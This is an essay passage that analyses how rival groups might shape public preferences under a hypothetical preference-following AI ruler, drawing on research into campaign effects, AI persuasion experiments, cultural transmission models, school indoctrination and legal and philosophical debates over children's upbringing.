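Rival campaigns cancel out if they are equally funded and equally persuasive. Television advertising in American presidential elections comes fairly close to this. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighboring counties that saw different numbers of ads because they were in different television markets. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but when one side's advertising lead grew by one standard deviation, its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage point.

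Even a small advertising effect can decide a close election. In Kellogg Insight's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* (2016), Spenkuch notes that George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many ads in Florida as Al Gore's in 2000. He estimates that with equal advertising, Bush would have lost about 2% of the popular vote relative to Gore, and would have lost the presidency. Neither campaign could have stopped advertising without risking defeat.

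Even when campaigns leave the result unchanged, they use up money, effort and attention that people could have used for something else. Druckman and Lupia stress in *Preference Change in Competitive Political Environments* that people can attend to only a tiny fraction of the information around them, so campaigners compete with everything else in a person's life. However, an audience that hears evidence from both sides may end up better informed.

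Campaigns that cancel each other out can also leave people angrier. Suppose an AI adds up everyone's satisfaction, and the leaders on both sides make their followers care 9% more about winning. The same side wins as before, but the losers now mind losing 9% more.

Many contests would be unequal anyway. One side may have more money or better access to the most capable AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that such access could come to decide contests of persuasion. And campaigns can cancel out only among groups that campaign. If two churches' campaigns over Sabbath closing cancel out, the shoppers who never organized have still had no influence on the argument.

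### Private groups under an AI ruler

Much of Kunievsky's model would apply to an AI that followed the majority. In the model, majority opinion already determines the policy, and the elite has a choice only when opinion is exactly tied. An AI could set policy the same way without changing the incentives.

Private groups don't take turns in government, however, so no group would have a period in which only it could move opinion. They would all campaign at once, as in a Tullock contest. The leading group would still want a margin that its rivals couldn't afford to overturn, but it might have to keep paying to maintain it. Converts may drift back, though Kunievsky assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it.

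Many private groups also have steadier aims than a government does. The elite is pulled toward polarization because it might want a different policy later. A church that is certain it will always want the Sabbath kept gains nothing from a divided public. For such a group, a semi-lock is a complete lock, since it will never want to change the policy it has fixed in place. When persuasion is expensive enough for a large majority to be safe, determined believers should therefore aim for near-consensus. The prediction of an even split fits a government or a company with shifting interests much better.

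The halfway mark matters because of majority rule. If the AI divided resources in proportion to support, each convert would bring a group about the same amount, and the group would keep persuading people until converting the next person took more resources than it brought in. No lead would be completely safe, but losing one would matter less.

Some campaign methods would stop working if an AI counted everyone's preferences, because turnout would no longer matter. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that advertising changed election results by bringing a candidate's own supporters to the polls and keeping some of the opponent's at home. Campaigners would instead have to convert people or, if the AI gave weight to strong feelings, make their existing supporters feel more strongly.

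Private groups also lack the state power that Dunleavy and Ward had in mind, but a group with a majority could get the AI to use that power for it, for example by funding the group's schools. In Kunievsky's model, both elites pay the same cost to move opinion. But if the first group to win a majority could lower its own costs and raise its rivals', a narrow early lead could become very hard to reverse, even though the AI was still following the majority.

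## How far adults' political views can be changed

The 1,000-person example assumed that converting one person costs 50 units. If campaigners almost never change adults' minds, the real cost could be too high for any group to pay.

Most researchers who study persuasion measure shifts on an attitude scale, such as a person's agreement with a policy rising from 40 to 50 out of 100 after she talks to a persuader. Some study votes, but ballots are secret, so they mostly rely on how people say they voted or will vote. A group living under a ruling AI would usually want a lasting change in other people's values, such as a new belief that everyone should keep the Sabbath. Very few researchers have measured such changes, and the main experiments with AI persuaders have not.

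### The case that campaigns barely persuade

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and left a random group of others alone. Their best estimate of the effect on vote choice was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed which candidate people preferred, but the effect faded before they voted. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai give a slightly higher estimate for political advertising, an effect on vote choice of less than one percentage point.

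The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. Propaganda therefore works mainly on people who were already inclined to agree with it.

German radio is a good test because the medium stayed the same while control of it changed. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with better and worse radio access. While the Weimar government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the broadcasts, the effect reversed within weeks, and radio later helped the party enroll members. Antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired where antisemitism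 had historically been low.

This partly supports Mercier. Propaganda that makes believers more fervent and repels everyone else is a poor way to win converts, although it would still be effective under a rule that adds up how strongly people feel. But the radio study found that control of the medium mattered a great deal. The near-zero average effects found in American elections can't show this, because both sides can buy airtime.

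Long conversations may also do more than leaflets and ads. In a 2016 field experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Few if any results in this research come closer to showing a change in values.

### What a conversation with an AI can do

An AI can hold millions of long conversations at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) draws on nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political position before and after. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. The researchers estimated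 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A persuasive model may also be inexpensive to build, since some extra training made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

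Other teams have had mixed results with these techniques. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive. But in the same study, conversations with AI immediately raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

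Views of presidential candidates are harder to change. In a *Nature* study, also published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat, two months before the 2024 election, with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Support moved by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author, calls the American shift "not a huge effect", though it was larger than he would expect from campaign ads. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points, and a test on legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts also produced a double-digit shift.

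The most likely explanation is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. If so, results on ordinary policy questions will overstate how easy it is to change someone's religious or moral convictions.

AI can also beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with debating champions, professional canvassers and members of the public on ten British policy questions, which the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. The AI moved people by about 14 points, the debaters by 8 and the canvassers by 7. The AI's advantage came from writing more. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

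Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The 48% is too high an estimate of how many the AI persuaded, because people with weak opinions give slightly different answers each time they are asked, and some of them would probably have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway.

Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. At least when people have little at stake, this counts against Mercier's view that they are good at vetting what strangers tell them. It also weakens the earlier assumption that an honest campaign would pay less per convert than a dishonest one.

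### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades. A month after the conversations, about a third of the shift remained in Lin's American experiment, and 36–42% remained in the 2025 British one. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the contest with the debaters again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

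A shift of 1.9 points after one 14-minute chat is still notable. Repeated chats might produce a larger shift, or they might have little further effect once a person has heard the arguments. The researchers list the effect of repeated chats among the questions for future work.

### From opinions to actions

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters of the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported it.

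An AI that counted everyone's preferences would already have counted those supporters, so the effects on attitudes are more relevant here, but they are also the ones that fade.

Campaigns have begun to use these systems. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people the group had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so her victory is little evidence that the texts mattered. The reply rate of about 1% is more informative because it limits how many people the chatbot could have persuaded.

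This is also why the new experiments don't refute the older finding that campaigns barely persuade. Traditional persuasion works well in experiments too. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 5 points. The team also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect a video ad would keep in the real world. Their median estimate was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The effect of chatbots may shrink just as much outside a paid survey.

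### The cost of a lasting convert

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. They paid for ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one, and each conversation cost $3.68, nearly all of it for the advertising. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays survey participants, cost $2.39 per conversation. Dividing these costs by the 5-point effect that remained after a month gives $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with their estimate of $100 for conventional video advertising.

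That comparison is shaky because it assumes that chatbots keep their full survey effect in the real world and that ads keep only 1% of theirs. If ads kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots.

The table below combines these prices with the later follow-up to give a rough cost range for a lasting convert. It divides the cost of a conversation, $2.39–$3.68, by the effect that remains, and treats a one-point shift in average attitude as one convert per hundred people. That assumption is generous, since the average can also shift by one point when everyone moves slightly and nobody changes sides. The last column is for a society of 130 million adults split 51 to 49, where the losing side needs about 1.3 million converts.

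| Effect counted | Cost per convert | Cost of overturning a 51–49 majority |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation (12.9 points) | $19–$29 | $24–$37 million |
| After about a month (5 points) | $48–$74 | $62–$96 million |
| After five to ten months (1.9 points) | $126–$194 | $160–$250 million |
| The same, if 14% of the effect survives outside surveys | $900–$1,400 | $1.2–$1.8 billion |
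| The same, if 1% survives | $12,600–$19,400 | $16–$25 billion |

If the AI consulted people only once, changed opinions would need to last only until that day, so the first row would apply. The later rows would apply if it kept following people's preferences.

Even the total in the fourth row is less than $30 for each of the roughly 64 million people on the losing side. An organized group that cared about the result could raise that total, and a state could afford the last row. So if money were the only obstacle, conversion would be affordable in every row, at least when opinion is nearly balanced.

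Reaching enough people is harder. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their Meta ad to 130 million American adults would yield around 57,000 votes, less than a twentieth of what the losing side would need. The cost of each additional convert would then rise steeply, as Kunievsky assumes in using a convex cost function.

This obstacle may be shrinking, because people increasingly seek out chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans turned to AI for election information before the November midterms. A chatbot company doesn't have to advertise to reach someone who has already asked its chatbot a question. If it decided how the chatbot answered, it could therefore persuade people far more cheaply than a church or party that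 had to recruit its own audience, much as the Nazis could once they controlled German radio.

The confidence interval on the 1.9-point effect alone would widen the range of $126 to $19,400 to about $70 to $92,000. The range also covers only opinions about policy. No experiment has measured what it costs to change an adult's moral or religious convictions. The cost could be many times higher, and some adults may not change them for a stranger however much is spent. Churches and political movements often recruit through friends and relatives. The AI experiments paired people with strangers, so they did not test how well that works.

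## Why children are the easiest people to convert

If the AI will count the preferences of today's children once they grow up, a group willing to wait can try to shape the children's values now instead of converting adults.

A young child has few settled moral or political views to overturn, and her upbringing lasts for years. A pupil who is in class for 800 hours a year spends 9,600 hours there over 12 years, while people in the contest between AI and human debaters talked for about 14 minutes. An AI that counted people's preferences from the age of 18 would count the child's for about 60 years, twice as long as those of someone converted at 50.

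The main drawback of converting children is having to wait for them to grow up. If the AI consulted people only once, next year, nobody would gain by converting six-year-olds. But if it kept following people's preferences, whoever controlled children's upbringing would have a large influence on what it did a few decades later. Whether parents or governments are entitled to that control is a separate moral question.

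### How values pass from parents to children

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how values spread from one generation to the next. Suppose everyone has one of two traits. People with trait A want every shop closed on the Sabbath, and people with trait B want them open. A share q of adults has trait A. Each parent has one child and tries to pass on their own trait. Parents with trait A succeed with probability d, and parents with trait B succeed with probability e. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population.

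| | Child ends up with A | Child ends up with B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent has A | d + (1 − d)q | (1 − d)(1 − q) |
| Parent has B | (1 − e)q | e + (1 − e)(1 − q) |

Adding up all the children gives A's share of the next generation:

q + q(1 − q)(d − e).

So A grows if its parents succeed more often than B's. If d and e never changed, the more successful side would eventually include everyone.

But parents choose how hard to try. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values, which they call "imperfect empathy". Here v is how much better an A parent thinks it is for the child to have A than B, and w is how much better a B parent thinks it is for the child to have B than A. Trying takes time and money. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) has a simple version of the model that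 sets this burden at d²/2 for a success rate of d.

An A parent's effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied someone with B, which has probability 1 − q. One more unit of d therefore brings a gain of (1 − q)v and costs d, so the parent stops when the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to B:

d = (1 − q)v and e = qw.

Minorities try harder because they can't rely on the neighbors. If v and w are both 0.6 and only 20% of adults have A, A's parents succeed 48% of the time and B's parents 12%. A's share rises to about 26% in the next generation and keeps rising until the two success rates are equal, at

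q = v/(v + w).

In this example, A's long-run share is one half. If A's parents cared twice as much as B's, it would be two thirds. The starting share makes no difference as long as both traits exist. The weight that a preference-following AI gives a group in the long run would then depend on how much the group's parents mind losing a child to the other side, regardless of the merits of the group's views.

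Leaders can take advantage of this. The 2023 review describes a model by Hauk and Mueller in which a leader who wants more followers exaggerates the difference between the groups by praising his own group's ways or disparaging the other's. Raising v from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift A's long-run share from 50% to 60%. The review also describes Wu and Zhang's model, which has two extreme ideologies and a moderate one. If parents at each extreme dislike the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they dislike the center, they try so much harder than moderate parents to pass on their ideology that the moderates eventually disappear.

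Much of this effort is wasted, as when rival campaigns cancel out, because only the difference between d and e affects each group's share of the next generation. If both groups in the example cut their success rates by 12 points, A's parents would succeed 36% of the time and B's parents would do nothing, but A's share would still reach 26%.

But whether minorities persist depends on how children learn. Bisin and Verdier also consider a version of their model where a parent's effort works only if the first outsider the child meets has the same trait. Minority parents then have a harder job than majority parents, and a trait that starts below a certain share of the population dies out. Small religious groups that run their own schools may be trying to avoid that situation.

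### When the majority trait decides policy

We have assumed so far that parents want to pass on their trait whether or not it is popular. *A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000) looks at tastes for things that a government provides only if a majority votes for them, such as museums or swimming pools. A parent who loves swimming has little reason to pass that on if the town will never build a pool. In this model, parents try to pass on their taste only if they expect people who share it to be a majority in the next generation.

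This reverses the earlier result. Small minorities give up, and a large majority grows until everyone shares its taste. If opinion is nearly balanced, the outcome depends on what people expect.

In the society where 48% want A and 52% want B, with the stakes v and w still at 0.6, expectations can decide the outcome. If everyone expects A to win the next generation, parents who want B stop trying, parents who want A succeed 31% of the time, and A's share rises to 56%. If everyone expects B to win, parents who want A stop trying and A's share falls to 41%. At these stakes, both expectations are self-fulfilling whenever A starts between about 41.5% and 58.5%. If v and w rise to 0.8, the range widens to about 38–62%.

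Bisin and Verdier think part of what ideologies do is convince supporters that their views will prevail, which gives them a reason to raise their children with those views. An AI that published forecasts of public opinion could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Organizing can also turn a minority into a majority. Suppose only 35% want A. Acting separately, A's parents would succeed at most 39% of the time, but they would need 66% to produce a majority. If B's side didn't organize in response, a church or party that got every A family to aim for 66% would win the next generation, and each of those families would be better off according to the model. Bisin and Verdier conclude that such organizers are most likely to appear in medium-sized minorities, because tiny ones can't win and large ones may not need help.

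The model fits preferences about things like swimming pools better than it fits religion. Jewish and Amish parents have raised children in their faith for centuries without any prospect of governing their countries. The 2001 model is more realistic for convictions like theirs, and losing power might make parents try harder to pass them on. A society under an AI that followed the majority would probably contain both kinds of trait.

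The 2000 paper also treats the voting rule as fixed. *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions* (Bisin and Verdier, 2024) lets culture and the distribution of political power change together, which is closer to the case of a majority that gets the AI to fund its schools.

### Why governments built schools

Governments have long competed with parents over children's values. In *Public Schooling, Indoctrination, and Totalitarianism* (1999), the economist John Lott compared countries over time and found that more totalitarian governments spent more on public education. School spending also followed much the same pattern as state ownership of television stations, and he concluded that governments use both to control what citizens learn. This is suggestive, but communist governments ran most things publicly, so we can't infer much about their reasons from high spending on schools.

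The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has more direct evidence about motive. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), she found that in three quarters of the countries that became democracies, most people had access to primary schooling before the transition, so voters' demands can't explain most of its early growth. Her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling in the rebel provinces to teach obedience and respect for authority.

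These rulers shaped children because they wanted adults who wouldn't revolt. If an AI that governed by people's preferences were powerful enough to prevent revolts, that motive would weaken, but a government that wanted to keep its policies would have a new reason to care about what children came to want.

### What the schools achieved

A reform of Chinese textbooks provides unusually clean evidence. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high school politics curriculum province by province, so students who started high school a year apart in the same province could have studied entirely different books. One of the textbook writers said "it will influence an entire generation of young people". In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared the difference between year groups in provinces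 that had just switched with the difference elsewhere.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and saw China as more democratic. They were also more skeptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets, as the government intended. These views shifted by around 10–20% of a standard deviation. For the median question, the books persuaded 8% of the students who would otherwise not have held the government's preferred view. Fear probably doesn't explain the results, since many students gave low ratings to the police and local government.

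The estimate may understate what schools can do, because it compares one official curriculum with another. But the students were an elite group, and the team surveyed them within about four years of leaving school, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts into middle age.

Even 8% could be enough to change policy. In the 1,000-person society, suppose that 500 young adults replace 500 older ones over thirty years. If the young would otherwise split like everyone else, 260 of them would support B. Converting 8% of them would bring A the 21 or so supporters it needs. A government that already pays for teachers and classrooms could attempt this for little more than the cost of new books and training.

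Evidence from Germany suggests that some effects last much longer. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, and classified people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to each of three questions about Jews. Germans born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be in this group than other Germans, of whom 3.6% were.

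The effect was larger where prejudice was already common. In the regression, the excess among people born in the 1930s is about 4.8 points in places where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before 1914, and about 11.5 points where they had won 20%. The first figure is less certain because the study recorded those parties' vote as zero in towns where they had no candidate. But it suggests that indoctrination didn't depend entirely on existing hatred.

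The effect on this generation was no larger in places with more radios or cinema seats, so Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and the Hitler Youth. They infer this by elimination, because both reached children all over Germany and left no unexposed region for comparison.

The regime's influence also outlasted its schools. In towns where indoctrination had worked best, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than the town's earlier history would predict. An earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), reports evidence that parents passed anti-Semitic attitudes to their children. A group that converts one generation may therefore convert part of the next without further effort.

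### Whether youth or long exposure matters more

Evidence from East Germany complicates the claim that children are the easiest people to convert. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that after reunification East Germans favored a larger role for the state than West Germans did. It estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear, but survey answers from 2017 suggest that it has been closing more slowly than that.

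Adults' preferences can change too, if the pressure continues for decades. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that communism's effect on preferences was especially strong among older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. Many of them had gone to school before the communist state existed. If only childhood mattered, the effect should have been largest among people who went to school under communism.

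It is also unclear how much of the effect came from teaching. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions indoctrination in schools as only one possible cause. People who have relied on the state for housing, work and pensions could come to expect its help without being taught to.

Children may be easier to convert largely because others have more access to them. Schools and parents routinely spend years with a child, but few organizations other than governments can hold an adult's attention for that long.

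### When indoctrination fails

The Chinese reform missed several of its aims. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but their support for environmental protection fell slightly, if anything. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen it as competing with economic growth. The new books had no statistically significant effect on national identity, political activity or cooperation with ethnic minorities.

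The Nazis controlled schools, youth groups and the media, yet half a century later only about one in ten of the generation that grew up under them were committed anti-Semites. Events after 1945 partly explain this, so later experience can undo much of what schools teach. In 1989, East Germans who had spent all their school years under communism joined the protests that brought down the regime.

Pressure on minority children to assimilate can backfire. After the First World War, some American states banned German from their schools. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka studied German-Americans who had been children under the bans in Ohio and Indiana. As adults, they were more likely to marry other German-Americans and less likely to volunteer for the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names. The Bisin–Verdier model offers a possible explanation, because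 in it parents have more reason to work at passing on their culture when they expect outside influences to draw their child away from it.

So a determined family can keep a hostile school from converting its children, at least when the family belongs to a close community. Schools seem to do better when parents agree with the lesson or don't much care. On a question that divides a society 52 to 48, many parents may not care much.

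### AI tutors

Kunievsky points out that school curricula are a slow and blunt way to shape opinion. China took six years to introduce its new textbooks, and every student in a province got the same ones. A company that supplied an AI tutor could change millions of lessons in a day and adapt each one to the child.

No one can yet measure how chatbots affect children's preferences over a whole childhood, because capable chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022. Persuasion experiments with adults are a poor substitute, because a child might talk to the same AI tutor every day and come to trust it.

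The Bisin–Verdier model does show why it would matter who chose the tutor. In a version by Carvalho that Bisin and Verdier describe, children whose parents fail to pass on their own trait adopt a mainstream one from an institution such as the school system, rather than copying a random adult. Suppose that institution were a single AI tutor that always taught A. Parents with trait B could no longer rely on anyone else to pass it on, so they would make their greatest effort and, with w at 0.6, succeed 60% of the time. The other 40% of their children would adopt A. B's share would fall from 52% to 31% in one generation and to 19% in two. The parents' extra effort would slow the decline but couldn't stop it, because no child of A parents would adopt B.

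If each family chose its own tutor, the effect could be the opposite. A tutor that shared the parents' faith would make them more likely to pass it on, and would spend more hours with the child than most parents can. Small groups would then survive more easily, and their children would be harder for outsiders to convert.

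## Who may shape a child's values, and when the child's preferences should count

Somebody influences a child's values before she is old enough to object, whether a family, a government or a company picks her tutor. Parents can't avoid this by staying silent. If they never mention religion, she will learn about it from friends, teachers and television, and probably grow up with different views than she would have had in a devout home. So an AI can't find out what a child would have wanted if nobody had influenced her, and its designers have to decide whose influence to accept.

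The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and Amish parents wanted theirs to stop after eighth grade. The state worried that some parents would deprive their children of an informed choice between the Amish way of life and the outside world. The Court replied that two more years of school would "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child". Keeping the children at home would also influence their religious future, so this point doesn't support either side.

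### How courts divide authority between parents and the state

In 1922, Oregon voters passed a law that made most children between 8 and 16 attend public schools. The state's lawyers argued that public schooling would make pupils more patriotic and more willing to defend the country, and that people might otherwise open private schools to teach disloyalty. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down. The Court held that a state has no general power to "standardize its children", though a state may inspect schools and require studies that are plainly essential to good citizenship.

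A good argument for parental authority is that it spreads control over upbringing among many people. Thousands of parents who disagree with one another can't easily push a whole generation toward the same values, but one education ministry can. Under an AI that followed the majority, the ministry would answer to whichever group held the majority, and that group could use the schools to keep it.

In *Yoder*, the Court sided with the Amish parents, partly because high school threatened the survival of their community. The Amish are an easy case because they mostly want others to leave them alone. A movement that taught its children that everyone should live by its rules could claim the same right, and under a preference-following AI those children's views would eventually affect people outside the movement. The Court considered whether Amish children might become a burden on society and found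 no evidence that they would, but it had no reason to consider how their values might affect the way society is governed.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since extended parents' rights. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), religious parents in Maryland wanted to withdraw their children from elementary school lessons that used storybooks about sexuality and gender. The Court ruled six to three that they could do so while their lawsuit continued. The school board had argued that the lessons merely exposed children to ideas their parents disliked. The majority disagreed and said the test was whether a lesson substantially interfered with a child's religious development, whatever the lesson was called. In March 2026, the Court also ruled against a California policy that required teachers to withhold information about children's gender identity from their parents, according to The Christian Post's *Supreme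 Court blocks California schools from hiding students' gender identity* (2026).

European judges have given schools more freedom. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education in Danish state schools. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one. It reasoned that almost any school subject has philosophical implications, so schools couldn't function if parents could veto all such teaching. But schools must present the material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and the state may not indoctrinate children in ways that fail to respect their parents' religious and philosophical convictions. The court also gave some weight to Danish parents' freedom to teach their children at home or use heavily subsidized private schools.

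A rule requiring every child to learn about rival views would fit the European standard fairly well, but American parents could challenge it under *Mahmoud*. Both courts based the limit on the parents' convictions, which the child may not share. In School Finance 101's *Parents' Rights?* (2026), Bruce Baker complains that in a century of cases on the extent of parents' control, the Supreme Court has said very little about what anyone owes the child.

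### What adults owe the child

Justice William Douglas, who partly dissented in *Yoder*, made a similar complaint. Only one of the three children in the case, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said she had left school because of her own religious beliefs. Douglas accepted that answer, but he wanted a court to hear the other two before it excused their parents. He argued that the future at stake was the children's, and that one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

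The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this concern into a theory in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that children have some rights they can't use yet but that adults can already violate. A six-year-old can't choose the religion or career she will want at 30, but her parents can rule some out long before then. Feinberg thought adults should hold these rights in trust for her and send her into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

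No upbringing can keep every possibility open. A child raised in a close religious community misses a secular childhood, and a child raised in a secular home may never feel at home in a faith. Trying to protect the future adult's choices is also circular, as Feinberg recognized, because that adult will be a product of her upbringing. He answered that a child gradually takes part in forming her own character, so adults can give her more say as she develops.

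For a preference-following AI, the most important of these possibilities to protect is the child's ability to change her mind later. Leaving school at 14 may rule out a career in physics, which is a loss to her but has little effect on how other people live. If she grows up unable to question her belief that everyone must keep the Sabbath, other people are affected too, because the AI governs partly by her preferences.

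A closed upbringing doesn't always destroy that ability. Douglas cited a researcher who found that 30% of members had left one Amish church in Pennsylvania, and other reports of rates up to 50%. These figures suggest that many Amish children could still choose another life. Douglas's own point was that children who leave may need the schooling their parents had refused.

In *Democratic Education* (1987), Amy Gutmann argues that a child's future fellow citizens have an interest in whether the child learns to weigh competing views, because adults in a democracy govern one another. She would divide authority over education among parents, citizens and professional teachers, and wouldn't let any of them use it to suppress rational debate about how to live. The argument applies equally well when an AI governs by people's preferences, because each adult's wishes then also affect everyone else. But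 somebody has to define good citizenship, and Oregon's lawyers had used the same idea to defend closing private schools.

John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a general system of state education would make people alike, molded to suit whoever controlled the government. He wanted the state to require every child to be educated, help poor families pay for it, and check the results through public examinations. On religion and politics, the examiners would ask only what opinions people held and on what grounds, and pupils wouldn't have to agree with any of them.

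Other philosophers would restrict parents directly. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton argues that parents, like governments, have great power over people who haven't consented to it, and shouldn't use it to enroll anyone in a religion. In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift would let parents take a child to church, because sharing what they care about is part of a close family relationship, which is very good for children. But they think parents have no further right to shape a child's values and must help her become able to judge for herself.

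Such limits would make it harder for a movement to treat its members' children as future supporters, but they could also increase indoctrination if a single institution took over the influence that parents lost. In the earlier example, a single AI tutor taught every child that shops should close on the Sabbath. Parents who wanted the shops open were free to resist the tutor, and 31% of the next generation still agreed with them. If a law had stopped those parents from trying, nobody in the next generation would have agreed with them.

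Someone would also have to monitor what parents told their children at home. Whoever did that would gain much of the control over upbringing that the restriction was meant to remove.

### One generation's power over the next

One generation might also gain control over all later ones, a danger C. S. Lewis described in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined "conditioners" who understood human nature so well that they could choose the values of everyone born after them. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how people would use them.

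Lewis knew that adults have always influenced children, and he cared about whether the adults held themselves to the values they taught. His example was a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he only thinks the belief would be useful, he is like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

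A preference-following AI would give adults a new reason to behave like the poultry-keeper. The leaders of a church could gain power by teaching children to keep the Sabbath, whether or not they believed in it themselves. But Lewis's distinction wouldn't help against sincere fanatics, who live by the rules they teach. It would also be hard to write into school law, because a believer and a cynic could teach identical lessons.

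The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks it worryingly plausible, though far from guaranteed, that AI will put some people in the conditioners' position. He adds that even a fully democratic process would involve very few people compared with everyone who would later live with its results.

Carlsmith rejects Lewis's argument that, without an objective morality, anyone who shapes other people's values is a tyrant. A parent deciding whether to teach a toddler to share can't just defer to the toddler's values, because the toddler doesn't have settled ones yet. Carlsmith compares young children to clay and says parents have to form them to some extent, with or without an objective morality to guide them. In his view, leaving the values of later generations to chance isn't clearly better, because blind natural processes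 and other people would then determine them.

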